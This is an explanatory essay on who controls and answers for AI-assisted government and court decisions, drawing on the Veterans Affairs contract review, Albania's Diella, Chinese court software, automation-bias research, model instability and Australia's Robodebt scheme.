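The instructions protected direct patient care, with a bedside nurse as the example. The label "munchable" applied to services several steps removed from care, diversity programmes, and work that the department's own employees could easily do. Judging whether employees could easily do the work requires knowing their skills and workload, and the model had no information about either.

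The code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, which is less than 7% of a 60-page contract with 2,500 characters per page. Government contracts often open with forms and standard terms, so a description of what the supplier does for patients could easily fall after the cutoff.

The choice of model made things worse. ProPublica reported that Lavingia had used outdated, inexpensive models, which estimated the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. Some of these contracts were worth as little as $35,000.

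The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The department maintained that its staff had reviewed the contracts, so this doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, but the list still directed busy reviewers to the flagged contracts first. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output.

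Lavingia had no evident wish to harm cancer research. He wrote a definition in a hurry, and the code applied it to every contract it processed. The suppliers had no chance to explain their work to the model. An official who wanted to get rid of particular suppliers could have done the same thing on purpose by writing a definition that fit them.

### Albania's minister for tenders

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving a machine an official title. Its National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) manages the state's databases, IT systems and e-Albania, the portal for public services. In January 2025 the agency launched a chatbot called Diella to help people find their way around the portal. Its avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. She is suing the government and claims that she agreed to this use for one year and only for the portal, according to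 *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). The government rejects her claim.

Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI bot, as a member of his new cabinet on 11 September 2025. Diella would award all public tenders, the competitions in which the state chooses private suppliers, according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025). Firstpost quoted Rama as saying that ministries would hand over this responsibility "step-by-step". He promised that tenders would become "100% free of corruption". The Express Tribune (2025) noted that the government gave no details about human oversight or safeguards against manipulation.

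Parliament approved the cabinet a week later. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Two large screens showed a pre-recorded video in which the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of favouritism. The software has no such ambitions or interests, but the people who write Diella's speeches or instructions may have their own.

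The post came with no separate ministry, staff or budget. AKSHI runs the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervise the system directly, and no parliamentary committee is responsible for it. Opposition members therefore have no formal place to ask what instructions the system has.

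There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender. Its known work is on the portal, where it had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped to issue more than 160,000 documents, according to a government video covered in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. In February 2026 it was still technically a chatbot, Shehu reported, and an IT expert she interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. About a year after the appointment, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. The people responsible had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to El País.

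The government has also scaled back its plans. It now says that human officials will always make the final decision, according to 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, which summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. He added that, contrary to the government's initial statements, losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

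Under the new purchasing model, AI would analyse risk and prepare documents. Businesses would no longer have to gather paperwork for each bid, because Diella would manage a virtual file on every one of them, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. This would spare honest companies a lot of work, but it would also let whoever maintains the files supply much of the record for every bidder. An outdated tax entry or a certificate missing from the file could get a bid rejected before anyone compared prices, and the official who signed the award might never learn that the company had held the certificate. Rama's promise of manual checks would help only if bidders could see and correct their own files. 24 Ore reports that the government has not clearly explained how the system will take in and weigh information.

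### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect both women of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. They accuse two other people, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of directing the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). When the New York Times asked Rama about the case the following month, he answered that "we have to wait and see", according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*.

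In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors allege AKSHI officials rigged tenders in favour of the group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The director and her deputy face charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and two owners of technology companies also face charges. At the time of the report, prosecutors had not indicted any of them and the investigation was continuing. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that police arrested Agasi later that month.

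These allegations concern the agency's other contracts. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and El País reports no sign that anyone has used the platform for wrongdoing.

One of the allegations suggests that people could steer even a flawless program by controlling which documents it receives. Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, says men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He says they released him when he agreed. According to 24 Ore, prosecutors suspect that the same group organised the kidnapping, but the case has not gone to trial. If his account is true, the kidnappers used threats to control what was in the record, and a program could have assessed every remaining document correctly without detecting that an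 appeal was missing.

Erjon Curraj, a digital transformation expert whom OCCRP interviewed, would ask who controls the system's data and who guarantees its integrity. In Diella's case, AKSHI is largely responsible for both, and its leaders are accused of rigging the kind of competition that Diella is supposed to clean up.

Supporters of the project can reasonably reply that the alleged scheme took place in a system that people ran, and that software that kept a complete log might have made it harder to hide. The case is therefore an argument against letting an agency that buys from technology companies also run the system that evaluates their bids, not against using AI in procurement at all.

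Finding someone else to run the system may be difficult in a small country. Verfassungsblog proposes that Albania test such systems in pilot programmes under parliamentary oversight, with independent technical and legal audits. Yet it names AKSHI and a parliamentary committee as bodies that could carry out and evaluate the pilots, even though the house arrests had already taken place. AKSHI has the staff and the access, so an outside auditor would depend on it for both unless the law gave the auditor its own.

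### Who runs the court's system

A minister normally answers to the prime minister, so Rama's influence over Diella is unusual mainly because it is hard to see. Courts, however, have to be able to rule against the government. Popotas (2026) warns in *AI and Judicial Independence* that people could doubt a court's autonomy if the executive or the legislature managed its data, selected the training material or controlled the design of its algorithms. He adds that AI could make older forms of pressure easier, such as cutting the courts' budget once the software is in place.

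The problem is clearest when the government is a party. If Lind loses at the agency, she can appeal to a court. Suppose the justice ministry runs the system that drafts the court's judgments and has instructed it to "Give considerable weight to the agency's established interpretation." One part of the government would then be Lind's opponent, and another would have written the instructions for drafting the judgment in her case. The ministry might have added that instruction because it wanted consistent rulings, and a human judge might well have reached the same view independently. But the judge would have had to hear argument about it first, and could have changed her mind.

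A private supplier probably doesn't care about housing benefit, but it may care a great deal about copyright, competition law and its own liability. It can also change a court's system for ordinary commercial reasons, by updating or retiring a model, as Google did with one of the models that Suttle and Lillis were testing. If the replacement is harder on tenants, the court may not notice for months, and it may have no right to the old version. The government can also put pressure on the supplier, since it is often both a regulator and a large customer.

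One response is to let each judge choose her own tool, so that no ministry or firm could influence every judge at once. But Popotas fears this would lead to unequal treatment, because different systems have different biases, and would put confidential deliberations at risk. A single official platform with verified data would reduce both problems, but would give whoever controls it influence over the whole court system. Popotas recognises that courts will need technicians to run any such platform, and wants them to be as free from pressure as judges. Few countries give their IT staff such protection, and a contractor's employee can lose her job much more easily than a judge.

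In *Rowicz*, a case about a much simpler system, a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Poland's automated method of assigning cases to judges, which the executive controls, undermines judicial independence. The software doesn't decide any disputes, but the choice of judge can affect the result as much as an instruction to the judge would. Suppose 3 of a court's 12 judges tend to favour the government. A single random draw has a 25% chance of picking one of them. If an operator can secretly discard an unwelcome result and draw again, up to twice, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, even though every draw is random.

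Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the court, gave his opinion in March 2026. As Popotas summarises it, EU law allows a fully automated random draw if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference, but not a national law that lets someone take a case away from a judge and reassign it without fixed criteria or stated reasons. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the distinction makes sense, because a random draw protects the parties only if nobody can secretly override it. That depends much more on who has access to the system than on how sophisticated the software is.

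### China's courts

Chinese courts use AI on a far larger scale, in a system that doesn't aim for judicial independence in the European sense. China's constitution protects courts from interference by administrative bodies, organisations and individuals. But the courts answer to the people's congresses and work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and higher courts supervise lower ones.

China's Supreme People's Court set national rules in December 2022 in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*. On paper, the rules allow only the lowest degree of delegation. AI may not replace judges however far the technology advances, and its output may serve only as a reference. Judges make the decisions and bear the responsibility, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

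The same document also encourages using AI to manage judges, including by warning about judgments that deviate from those in similar cases, automatically checking for irregular conduct, and preventing corruption. A warning doesn't change the judgment, but it can influence the judge. Suppose sentences for an offence average 36 months in the cases that the software treats as similar, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and a supervisor gets an alert whenever a sentence is more than two standard deviations from the average. A judge who thinks 20 months is right can impose it and explain herself to the supervisor, or she can impose 24 months and avoid the conversation. If she chooses 24, the defendant spends four more months in prison, and the official record presents the sentence as the judge's free decision.

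Whoever defines "similar" therefore has considerable influence over sentencing. Leaving out cases in which the defendant had repaid the victim, for example, would raise the average sentence and make lenient ones look more unusual. The parties couldn't argue against that choice unless they knew about it.

It is unclear how free judges are to ignore the software in practice. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post, citing an account by court officials, reported that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The rules issued that December are hard to reconcile with such a duty. The officials may also have exaggerated the reach of their own system, and practice probably varies among thousands of courts.

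The software may also protect judges. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, which mainly predicts that AI will weaken courts, has a footnote citing Deng (2019) on how judicial independence in China may have increased, partly because of AI. One plausible reason is that a judge under pressure from a local official can point to the software's recommendation and explain that departing from it would trigger an alert.

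If so, the judge becomes more independent of local officials but less independent of the courts' national leadership. This would probably help a litigant whose opponent is the mayor's cousin. But when a case matters to the leadership in Beijing, the litigant might be worse off, because a sympathetic local judge would have less room to help.

Satterthwaite makes a common recommendation, that the judiciary rather than the government should be responsible for adopting any AI that could affect judges' decisions. That would keep the ministry out of Lind's appeal. But the Chinese rules came from a supreme court, and the pressure they could create comes from senior judges and court managers. Popotas says a judge should be independent of other judges too. A court system that runs its own AI would still need rules about who may see an individual judge's deviations and whether those deviations can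 affect her promotion.

### Whether published instructions would expose pressure

People who favour machine decisions can draw a different conclusion from these cases. Governments have always put pressure on judges and officials, mostly through private conversations, hints about promotion and appointments. Outsiders rarely find evidence of this, and the official may not admit even to herself that she gave in. Instructions to a machine have to be written down, so if the operator had to publish them, political pressure that now goes unseen would leave a dated public record.

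The Veterans Affairs review gives this argument some support. Once ProPublica had the code, experts could read the definition of "munchable", see that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and explain what was wrong with both. If a few officials had skimmed the same contracts, reporters would have had to reconstruct what each of them had read and why they objected. But ProPublica got the code after the review, from someone willing to provide it. The argument works for a government that publishes its instructions in advance, but governments that want to hide pressure are the least likely to do so.

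In Lind's case, publication would let a welfare lawyer compare the old and new lines about registered vehicles and see that the agency had shifted the burden of proof. She could then challenge the change in court before thousands of people lost their benefits. She had no such opportunity when officers relied on their own habits.

Other changes are harder to recognise from the text. An instruction to "focus on the most reliable documents" looks harmless, but it could cause people with handwritten letters to lose thousands of claims. Readers would need to test it on actual files to find out. They also couldn't learn from the published instructions what was in the training data, why a strict model was chosen, or whether a search program leaves out the ninth attachment. An official who knew that journalists read the instructions would have good reason to use one of these methods instead.

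The published instructions may also differ from the ones the system is using. In July 2025, after xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages. The company said a software update had restored a set of retired instructions for about 16 hours. By that account nobody intended to deceive anyone, but a person who relied on the published version could have been wrong about which instructions the model had been given.

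Publishing the instructions also has a drawback, because it lets parties tailor their submissions to them. A landlord who reads that the model gives weight to "repeated observation by a third party" will know what to write in his email. The same is true of any published law, though, and courts have long accepted it because people can't follow or challenge rules they have never seen. Secrecy would also handicap Lind more than the agency, which knows the instructions because it wrote them.

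So publishing the instructions would probably expose crude pressure and make subtle pressure harder to apply. It would do less to identify the people responsible. A minister can telephone the person who edits the instructions, just as he might once have telephoned a judge, and the published file would show the new wording but not the call.

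## The person who signs: when human review is real and when it is a formality

Even when a minister has influenced a system's instructions, an official usually has to sign the decision before it takes effect. Courts and governments rely heavily on that signature. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) covers a position statement that requires judges in England and Wales to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, and holds them fully accountable for it. China's rules also leave the decision to the judge. The officer handling Lind's claim can catch a bad instruction about registered cars if she reads the file and forms her own view, but if she only glances at it before signing, the instruction takes effect unchecked.

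Having a "human in the loop", a person inside an otherwise automated process, therefore guarantees very little. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached this conclusion in September 2026 and wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses the committee's report alongside Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume people can do checks that, on the evidence, they can't do reliably.

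### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine is usually right. Even diligent people can have it. Suppose 98% of the drafts in Lind's agency are correct, and checking one properly against the file takes 15 minutes. An officer who checks every draft will find, on average, one error every twelve and a half hours. If only 80% of the drafts were correct, she would find one every 75 minutes. Checking becomes less rewarding as the system improves, and an officer with a backlog will probably learn to skim.

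Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could delegate an estimate to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human. When they had to hand over the decision completely, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in the result. They adjusted the algorithm's recommendations less often than the human's, although the two sets were almost identical. Their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate.

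In this experiment, people were more willing to use the algorithm when they could review its output, but their reviewing made the results worse. However, the participants were making estimates, not deciding legal disputes. An officer who can phone Lind's landlord may make better corrections because she can get information the model lacks.

### What judges do with recommendations

Much of the evidence about real judges comes from American bail hearings, where some courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a study in which judges who received the score's recommendations followed them 70% of the time.

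That figure doesn't reveal how much the recommendations influenced the judges, because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. Suppose a judge adopts the recommendation automatically in a fraction *J* of cases and otherwise decides as she would have done alone. If her own view matches the recommendation in a fraction *q* of cases, her total rate of agreement is

*J* + (1 − *J*)*q*

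If a judge agrees with 70% of the machine's recommendations, and would match 60% of them when deciding for herself (*q*), she has deferred in 25% of her cases (*J*). If *q* is also 70%, she has not deferred at all. To estimate *q*, researchers therefore need to know what similar judges decide without the recommendation.

Even then, an experiment may not predict what happens in routine use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's decisions as depending partly on the design of the experiment, including which cases get a recommendation. A judge may think harder about a score when scores come once a week than when every file has one.

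The bail research gives some support to trusting human review. According to *Man and machine*, several studies found that judges often override recommendations, and laboratory studies found that recommendations have only modest effects on people's predictions. But overriding a recommendation doesn't always improve the decision. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were good at spotting what mattered in the additional information they had.

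These results may not carry over to language models. A draft judgment is probably harder for a judge to reject than a risk score, because the judge would have to write another one and because the draft, unlike the score, comes with reasons.

### How a weak check can be worse than none

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, doubted in August 2026 that there would be a lasting distinction between letting a machine decide and letting it assist a judge, which seems safer. He said that if a judge has 1,000 machine recommendations to consider, economic and time pressure will inevitably lead her to approve them (reported in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026)). To get through them in a 40-hour week, she would have 2.4 minutes for each.

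If the judge approves nearly everything, the parties get roughly the decisions they would have got from full delegation, and they may get them from a worse system. Suppose a ministry would let a model decide benefit claims alone only if it got no more than 3% of them wrong. Its current model gets 10% wrong, so the ministry adds human reviewers, expecting them to catch four mistakes out of five and bring the error rate down to 2%. If they catch only one in ten, the rate is 9%. On 200,000 claims, that is 18,000 wrong decisions, compared with at most 6,000 if the ministry had insisted on a model that met the 3% limit without reviewers.

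The reviewer's presence can also remove legal protections. Some laws give people extra rights when a machine decides about them, and an agency can try to avoid those laws by having a person sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores. Lind might be less likely to complain, too, if she believes an officer has weighed her letter.

Dame Victoria Sharp, another senior English judge, expects the change to be gradual. The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* reports her prediction that courts will move from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores, and eventually to standardised outcomes. Each step can look like assistance, but if a summary of Lind's file leaves out the lease, a judge who reads only that summary can't correct the omission, however carefully she reads.

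The argument has limits, because even an officer who skims would stop a letter to Lind about South African farmers. She might also refuse an obviously unlawful order, or notice that refusals had suddenly doubled. A weak reviewer is worse than none mainly when the people who choose the system rely on her to catch ordinary mistakes.

### Training people to check

At a November 2026 conference on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, warned that automation bias becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable, and that the human in the loop may gradually become a rubber stamp. He thought the greater long-term danger was that people will lose the ability to tell when the machine is wrong, according to Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026).

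He explained that junior lawyers learn by reading 50 cases and gradually developing a sense of which ones matter, by drafting notes that someone more experienced criticizes, and by making bad points and finding out why they are bad. A firm that gives this work to AI may be more productive this year but have nobody able to supervise the AI in ten years. Judges who stop researching and writing could lose the same skills. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he called it an "extraordinary situation" to insist that a human check AI-written judgments while eliminating the training that makes checking possible.

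Sales suggested that some lawyers, and perhaps judges, may need to train without AI. Firms might employ fewer lawyers but invest much more in each. One reader of Legal Cheek's report called this outdated and argued that junior lawyers need practice with the tools they will use, since assessing AI output takes the same judgment as assessing other research. The two kinds of training are compatible. But practice with a tool teaches people to recognise errors only if someone tells them when they miss one, and an officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out.

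Sales suggested that AI might decide some specialist matters first, including welfare claims, with a human court able to review the result. Lind's dispute would fit that description. The proposal depends on judges still being able to find the AI's mistakes, but Sales thinks the training that gives them this ability is disappearing.

### Rewording the question and asking again

The signer may fail to stop a bad decision, and she can also steer the decision herself. An officer with a chat window can ask, "Does the brother normally live with Ms Lind?" or "Has Ms Lind proved that her brother lives elsewhere?" The second question puts the burden of proof on Lind, as the edited instruction did, but it affects only Lind's case and doesn't appear in the agency's instructions.

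An officer may not even have to change the question to get a different answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 split decisions of the US federal courts of appeals to test whether models give the same answer when asked exactly the same question again. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in the format that Suttle and Lillis also used, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. Three models then had to say which party should win.

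Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model every question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each next word, to zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, at a fixed temperature of 1, and it was unstable on 14 of them.

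The cause isn't certain, because the companies keep the details of their systems private. Possibly, different servers do the arithmetic in a slightly different order, and small rounding differences then change a word. An agency that rents a model may therefore get a different decision when it replays a case, even with the same file and saved settings.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight given to the arguments. A reviewer who sees one such draft will find nothing wrong with it and cannot know that the next one would have reached the opposite result.

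These were hard questions, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that they required a model to weigh every issue in a case rather than interpret a phrase such as "normally lives". The models are also old, but the newer ones that Suttle and Lillis tested didn't always repeat their answers either.

Small amounts of instability still matter if someone can keep asking. Suppose the model would restore Lind's benefit in 70% of runs and confirm the cut in 30%, which is the same as 14 answers to 6 in a set of 20. An officer who wants to confirm the cut runs the model until it produces the draft she wants, up to five times. If the runs are independent, her chance of getting that draft at least once is

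1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The table gives the chance for other levels of instability.

| Share of runs that confirm the cut | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

A colleague who wanted to help Lind could use the same method and, with five tries, would get a draft restoring the benefit 99.8% of the time. Both officers would use the same model, instructions and file, and either could truthfully say that the model wrote the decision. Yet Lind's chance of losing is 83% with the first officer and 0.2% with the colleague.

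Even without a bad motive, an officer who reruns only the drafts that surprise her will move the results towards what she already expected, and she may think of this as careful checking. The agency could prevent this by running every claim five times and using the majority result. The cut would then stand in 16% of cases like Lind's, whichever officer handled them. But if the agency saves only the draft that the officer signs, nobody can tell whether she signed the first draft or the fifth.

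### Two judgments written with AI

A justice of the peace in Oristano, Sardinia, who handles minor civil disputes, ruled against a local company and left part of a chatbot's reply in the judgment. In the reply, the chatbot offered to write a paragraph in the style of a judgment, following the approach the judge wanted. The company's lawyers called this an obvious abuse and appealed, but lost, according to Niezalezna.pl's *Sędzia korzystał z AI?* (2026).

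The appeal court in Cagliari accepted that the judge had used a chatbot, but held that the pasted text did not in itself prove that he had let it interpret the law, assess the evidence or make the decision. A 2025 Italian law allows AI in the courts only for preparatory work, and the court treated the chatbot's role as marginal. The company has taken the case to Italy's supreme court.

An Argentine appeal court annulled a 2025 ruling from Esquel, a town in Patagonia, over the judge's use of AI.

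The Cagliari court was right that the pasted text doesn't prove delegation. If anything, the offer to follow the judge's approach suggests that he had already chosen one. But a judge who chooses a result and then has a language model write the reasons may never discover that the reasons don't work, because the model can write a fluent paragraph for either side. Judges sometimes change their minds while writing, when an argument that seemed convincing turns out to be hard to put on paper.

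The full exchange with the chatbot might settle who decided what, but the judge normally holds that record. Under the Cagliari approach, the losing party therefore has to prove something from evidence in the judge's hands. Annulling the judgment avoids this difficulty by resolving the doubt against the judgment. But the parties may then have to argue their case again, even if the judge used the chatbot only to tidy up his prose.

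Neither approach would catch a judge who deleted the visible traces of AI, and annulling judgments because of such traces may mostly teach judges to delete them. The Sardinian company learned about the chatbot because the chatbot's reply was still in the text. If the judge had handed over the entire decision and deleted the reply, the lawyers would probably have had no grounds for appeal.

### Time, the file, competence and disagreement

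A signature is a real check only if the reviewer has enough time to reach a different conclusion and reject the draft. If signing takes two minutes and rejecting takes an hour of rewriting and a written explanation to a supervisor, an officer with a daily target will sign drafts she has doubts about. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her own judgment. An agency takes away some of that power if it counts rejections against her in a performance review.

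She also needs the file itself. One of twelve British judges interviewed described having an assistant analyse cases and prepare a chronology, then going back to the cases and the individual documents before writing the judgment (Smith, in *No judicial drones*). Lind's officer would also have to go back to the documents to find the lease in the ninth attachment. She should be able to read the model's instructions too. Otherwise she may accept a draft that says Lind has failed to prove where her brother lives, without realising that the law never required Lind to prove it.

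Ensuring that reviewers are competent is harder. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who issued the English position statement, called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after asking it to do a task he was about to do himself. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. Reviewers are rarely in such a good position. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of research on automated decision aids, human oversight is more feasible when people have experience of making the decisions without the system. Lind's agency may have officers with that experience now, but those it hires next year may never have decided a claim without the system.

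An agency can check whether its reviewers ever disagree with the system. If an officer has signed 2,000 drafts and changed none, either the system is almost perfect or she isn't really reviewing them. But a plausible rate of disagreement doesn't prove that she is. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 drafts are wrong, and each draft has only two possible results, so that changing a correct draft makes it wrong. An officer who changed 100 drafts at random would disagree with the system as often as it erred, but on average she would correct 5 drafts and make 95 correct ones wrong.

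| Officer | Drafts changed | Errors corrected | Correct drafts made wrong | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Changes 5% at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Reads the files | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |

The second and third officers disagree with the system equally often, but the second nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. Setting a target for how often officers disagree would be a mistake, because an officer could meet it by changing drafts at random.

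The agency has to measure whether officers disagree with the drafts that are wrong. It could mix test files with known errors, such as a draft that ignores a lease, into their normal work and remove them before any letter goes out. If an officer catches 30 of 50 errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches almost none. The agency could then decide how reliable the model has to be before it is used on Lind's claim.

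## Accountability: who answers for the decision

Lind's agency could measure how many mistakes its officers miss by mixing test files into their work, but that wouldn't settle who has to answer for the mistake in her case. Accountability is an identifiable person's duty to explain a decision to a body that can impose consequences. It requires a person who can't disown the decision, a body with the authority to question her, a duty to answer truthfully, and a possible penalty or correction. An officer who telephones Lind to explain and apologise hasn't been held accountable, because Lind has no power over her. Nor has she been held accountable if a supervisor quietly moves her to another desk without hearing her explanation.

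Causal responsibility covers more people than accountability does. The landlord who exaggerated how often he saw the brother helped to cause the cut, but he doesn't have to explain how the agency decides claims. Legal liability differs from both. It is a duty to pay compensation or accept a punishment, and a court can enforce it. A minister can lose his post over a scandal without owing anyone money, and an agency can pay compensation even if none of its staff ever had to explain what they did.

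### How everyone can point to someone else

The cut to Lind's benefit might have three causes. A policy official wrote the instruction that puts the burden of proof on her, a contractor set up the search program that left out her lease, and an officer signed the draft without opening the file. Lind would have kept her benefit if any one of them had done better, so each can truthfully tell an investigator that either of the others could have prevented the cut. The developer can add that it never recommended its model for housing claims.

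If the instruction and the missing lease were each enough to produce the cut, the usual test of causation gives an odd result. Under that test, something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Correcting only one of the two would not have prevented the cut, so neither counts as a cause.

A "responsibility gap" is a harm for which nobody had the knowledge and control that blame normally requires. Lind's case isn't really one, because each of these people controlled something and could have known what would follow. The agency has never decided which of them must answer for what. The model's tendency to discount handwritten letters comes closer to a gap, since nobody chose it. But somebody decided to use the model on handwritten letters without first testing it on them, and that person can explain why.

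Institutions often hold whoever signs a decision responsible for it. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, tells judges that ultimate responsibility will always remain with the "flesh-and-blood judge". That is reasonable for a judge, who has a secure post and can usually decline to use the software, but much less so for a benefits officer who didn't choose the model, can't see its instructions and has a few minutes for each draft. Punishing her for a decision caused by those instructions would satisfy a complaint but leave them in place for the next claimant. It would also benefit the people who wrote them, because only she would be blamed.

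Excusing the officer altogether would remove one of her reasons to read the file. A fairer arrangement would make each person answer for what they could have changed. The officer would have to explain why she didn't open the file, and the policy official would have to explain why the instruction moved the burden of proof.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations. Its overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), draws on 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses.

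The software followed fixed rules. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, obtained the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office and compared it with what each recipient had declared. If the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the software calculated an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.

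A hypothetical student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the next 13, when she earns nothing. The program averages her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the program calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It bills her for $5,525, or about $6,078 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

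The same calculation would have been correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but many people on low incomes don't have such steady pay. According to The Conversation, about 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 based a person's entitlement on her actual income in each fortnight, which an average can't establish. The scheme also moved the burden of proof, as the edited instruction about registered cars does in Lind's case. Recipients had to disprove the debt with payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so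 officials could have expected the program to apply averaging to most of the people it wrote to.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt's first stage covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken those officers 43 years. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The following year it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero the debts based on averaging, according to a library summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report.

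### Who knew, and what happened to them

The Robodebt program applied the rule that officials had given it, so the Royal Commission could concentrate on what those officials knew.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and its policy staff gave similar advice. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time. But Human Services knew the conclusion by February 2015, when it told ministers in a written brief that Social Services considered a change in the law necessary. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the brief on 20 February, approving further work on the scheme and on the necessary changes to the law.

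Eleven days later, a draft Cabinet proposal stated that the scheme needed no legislation. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away.

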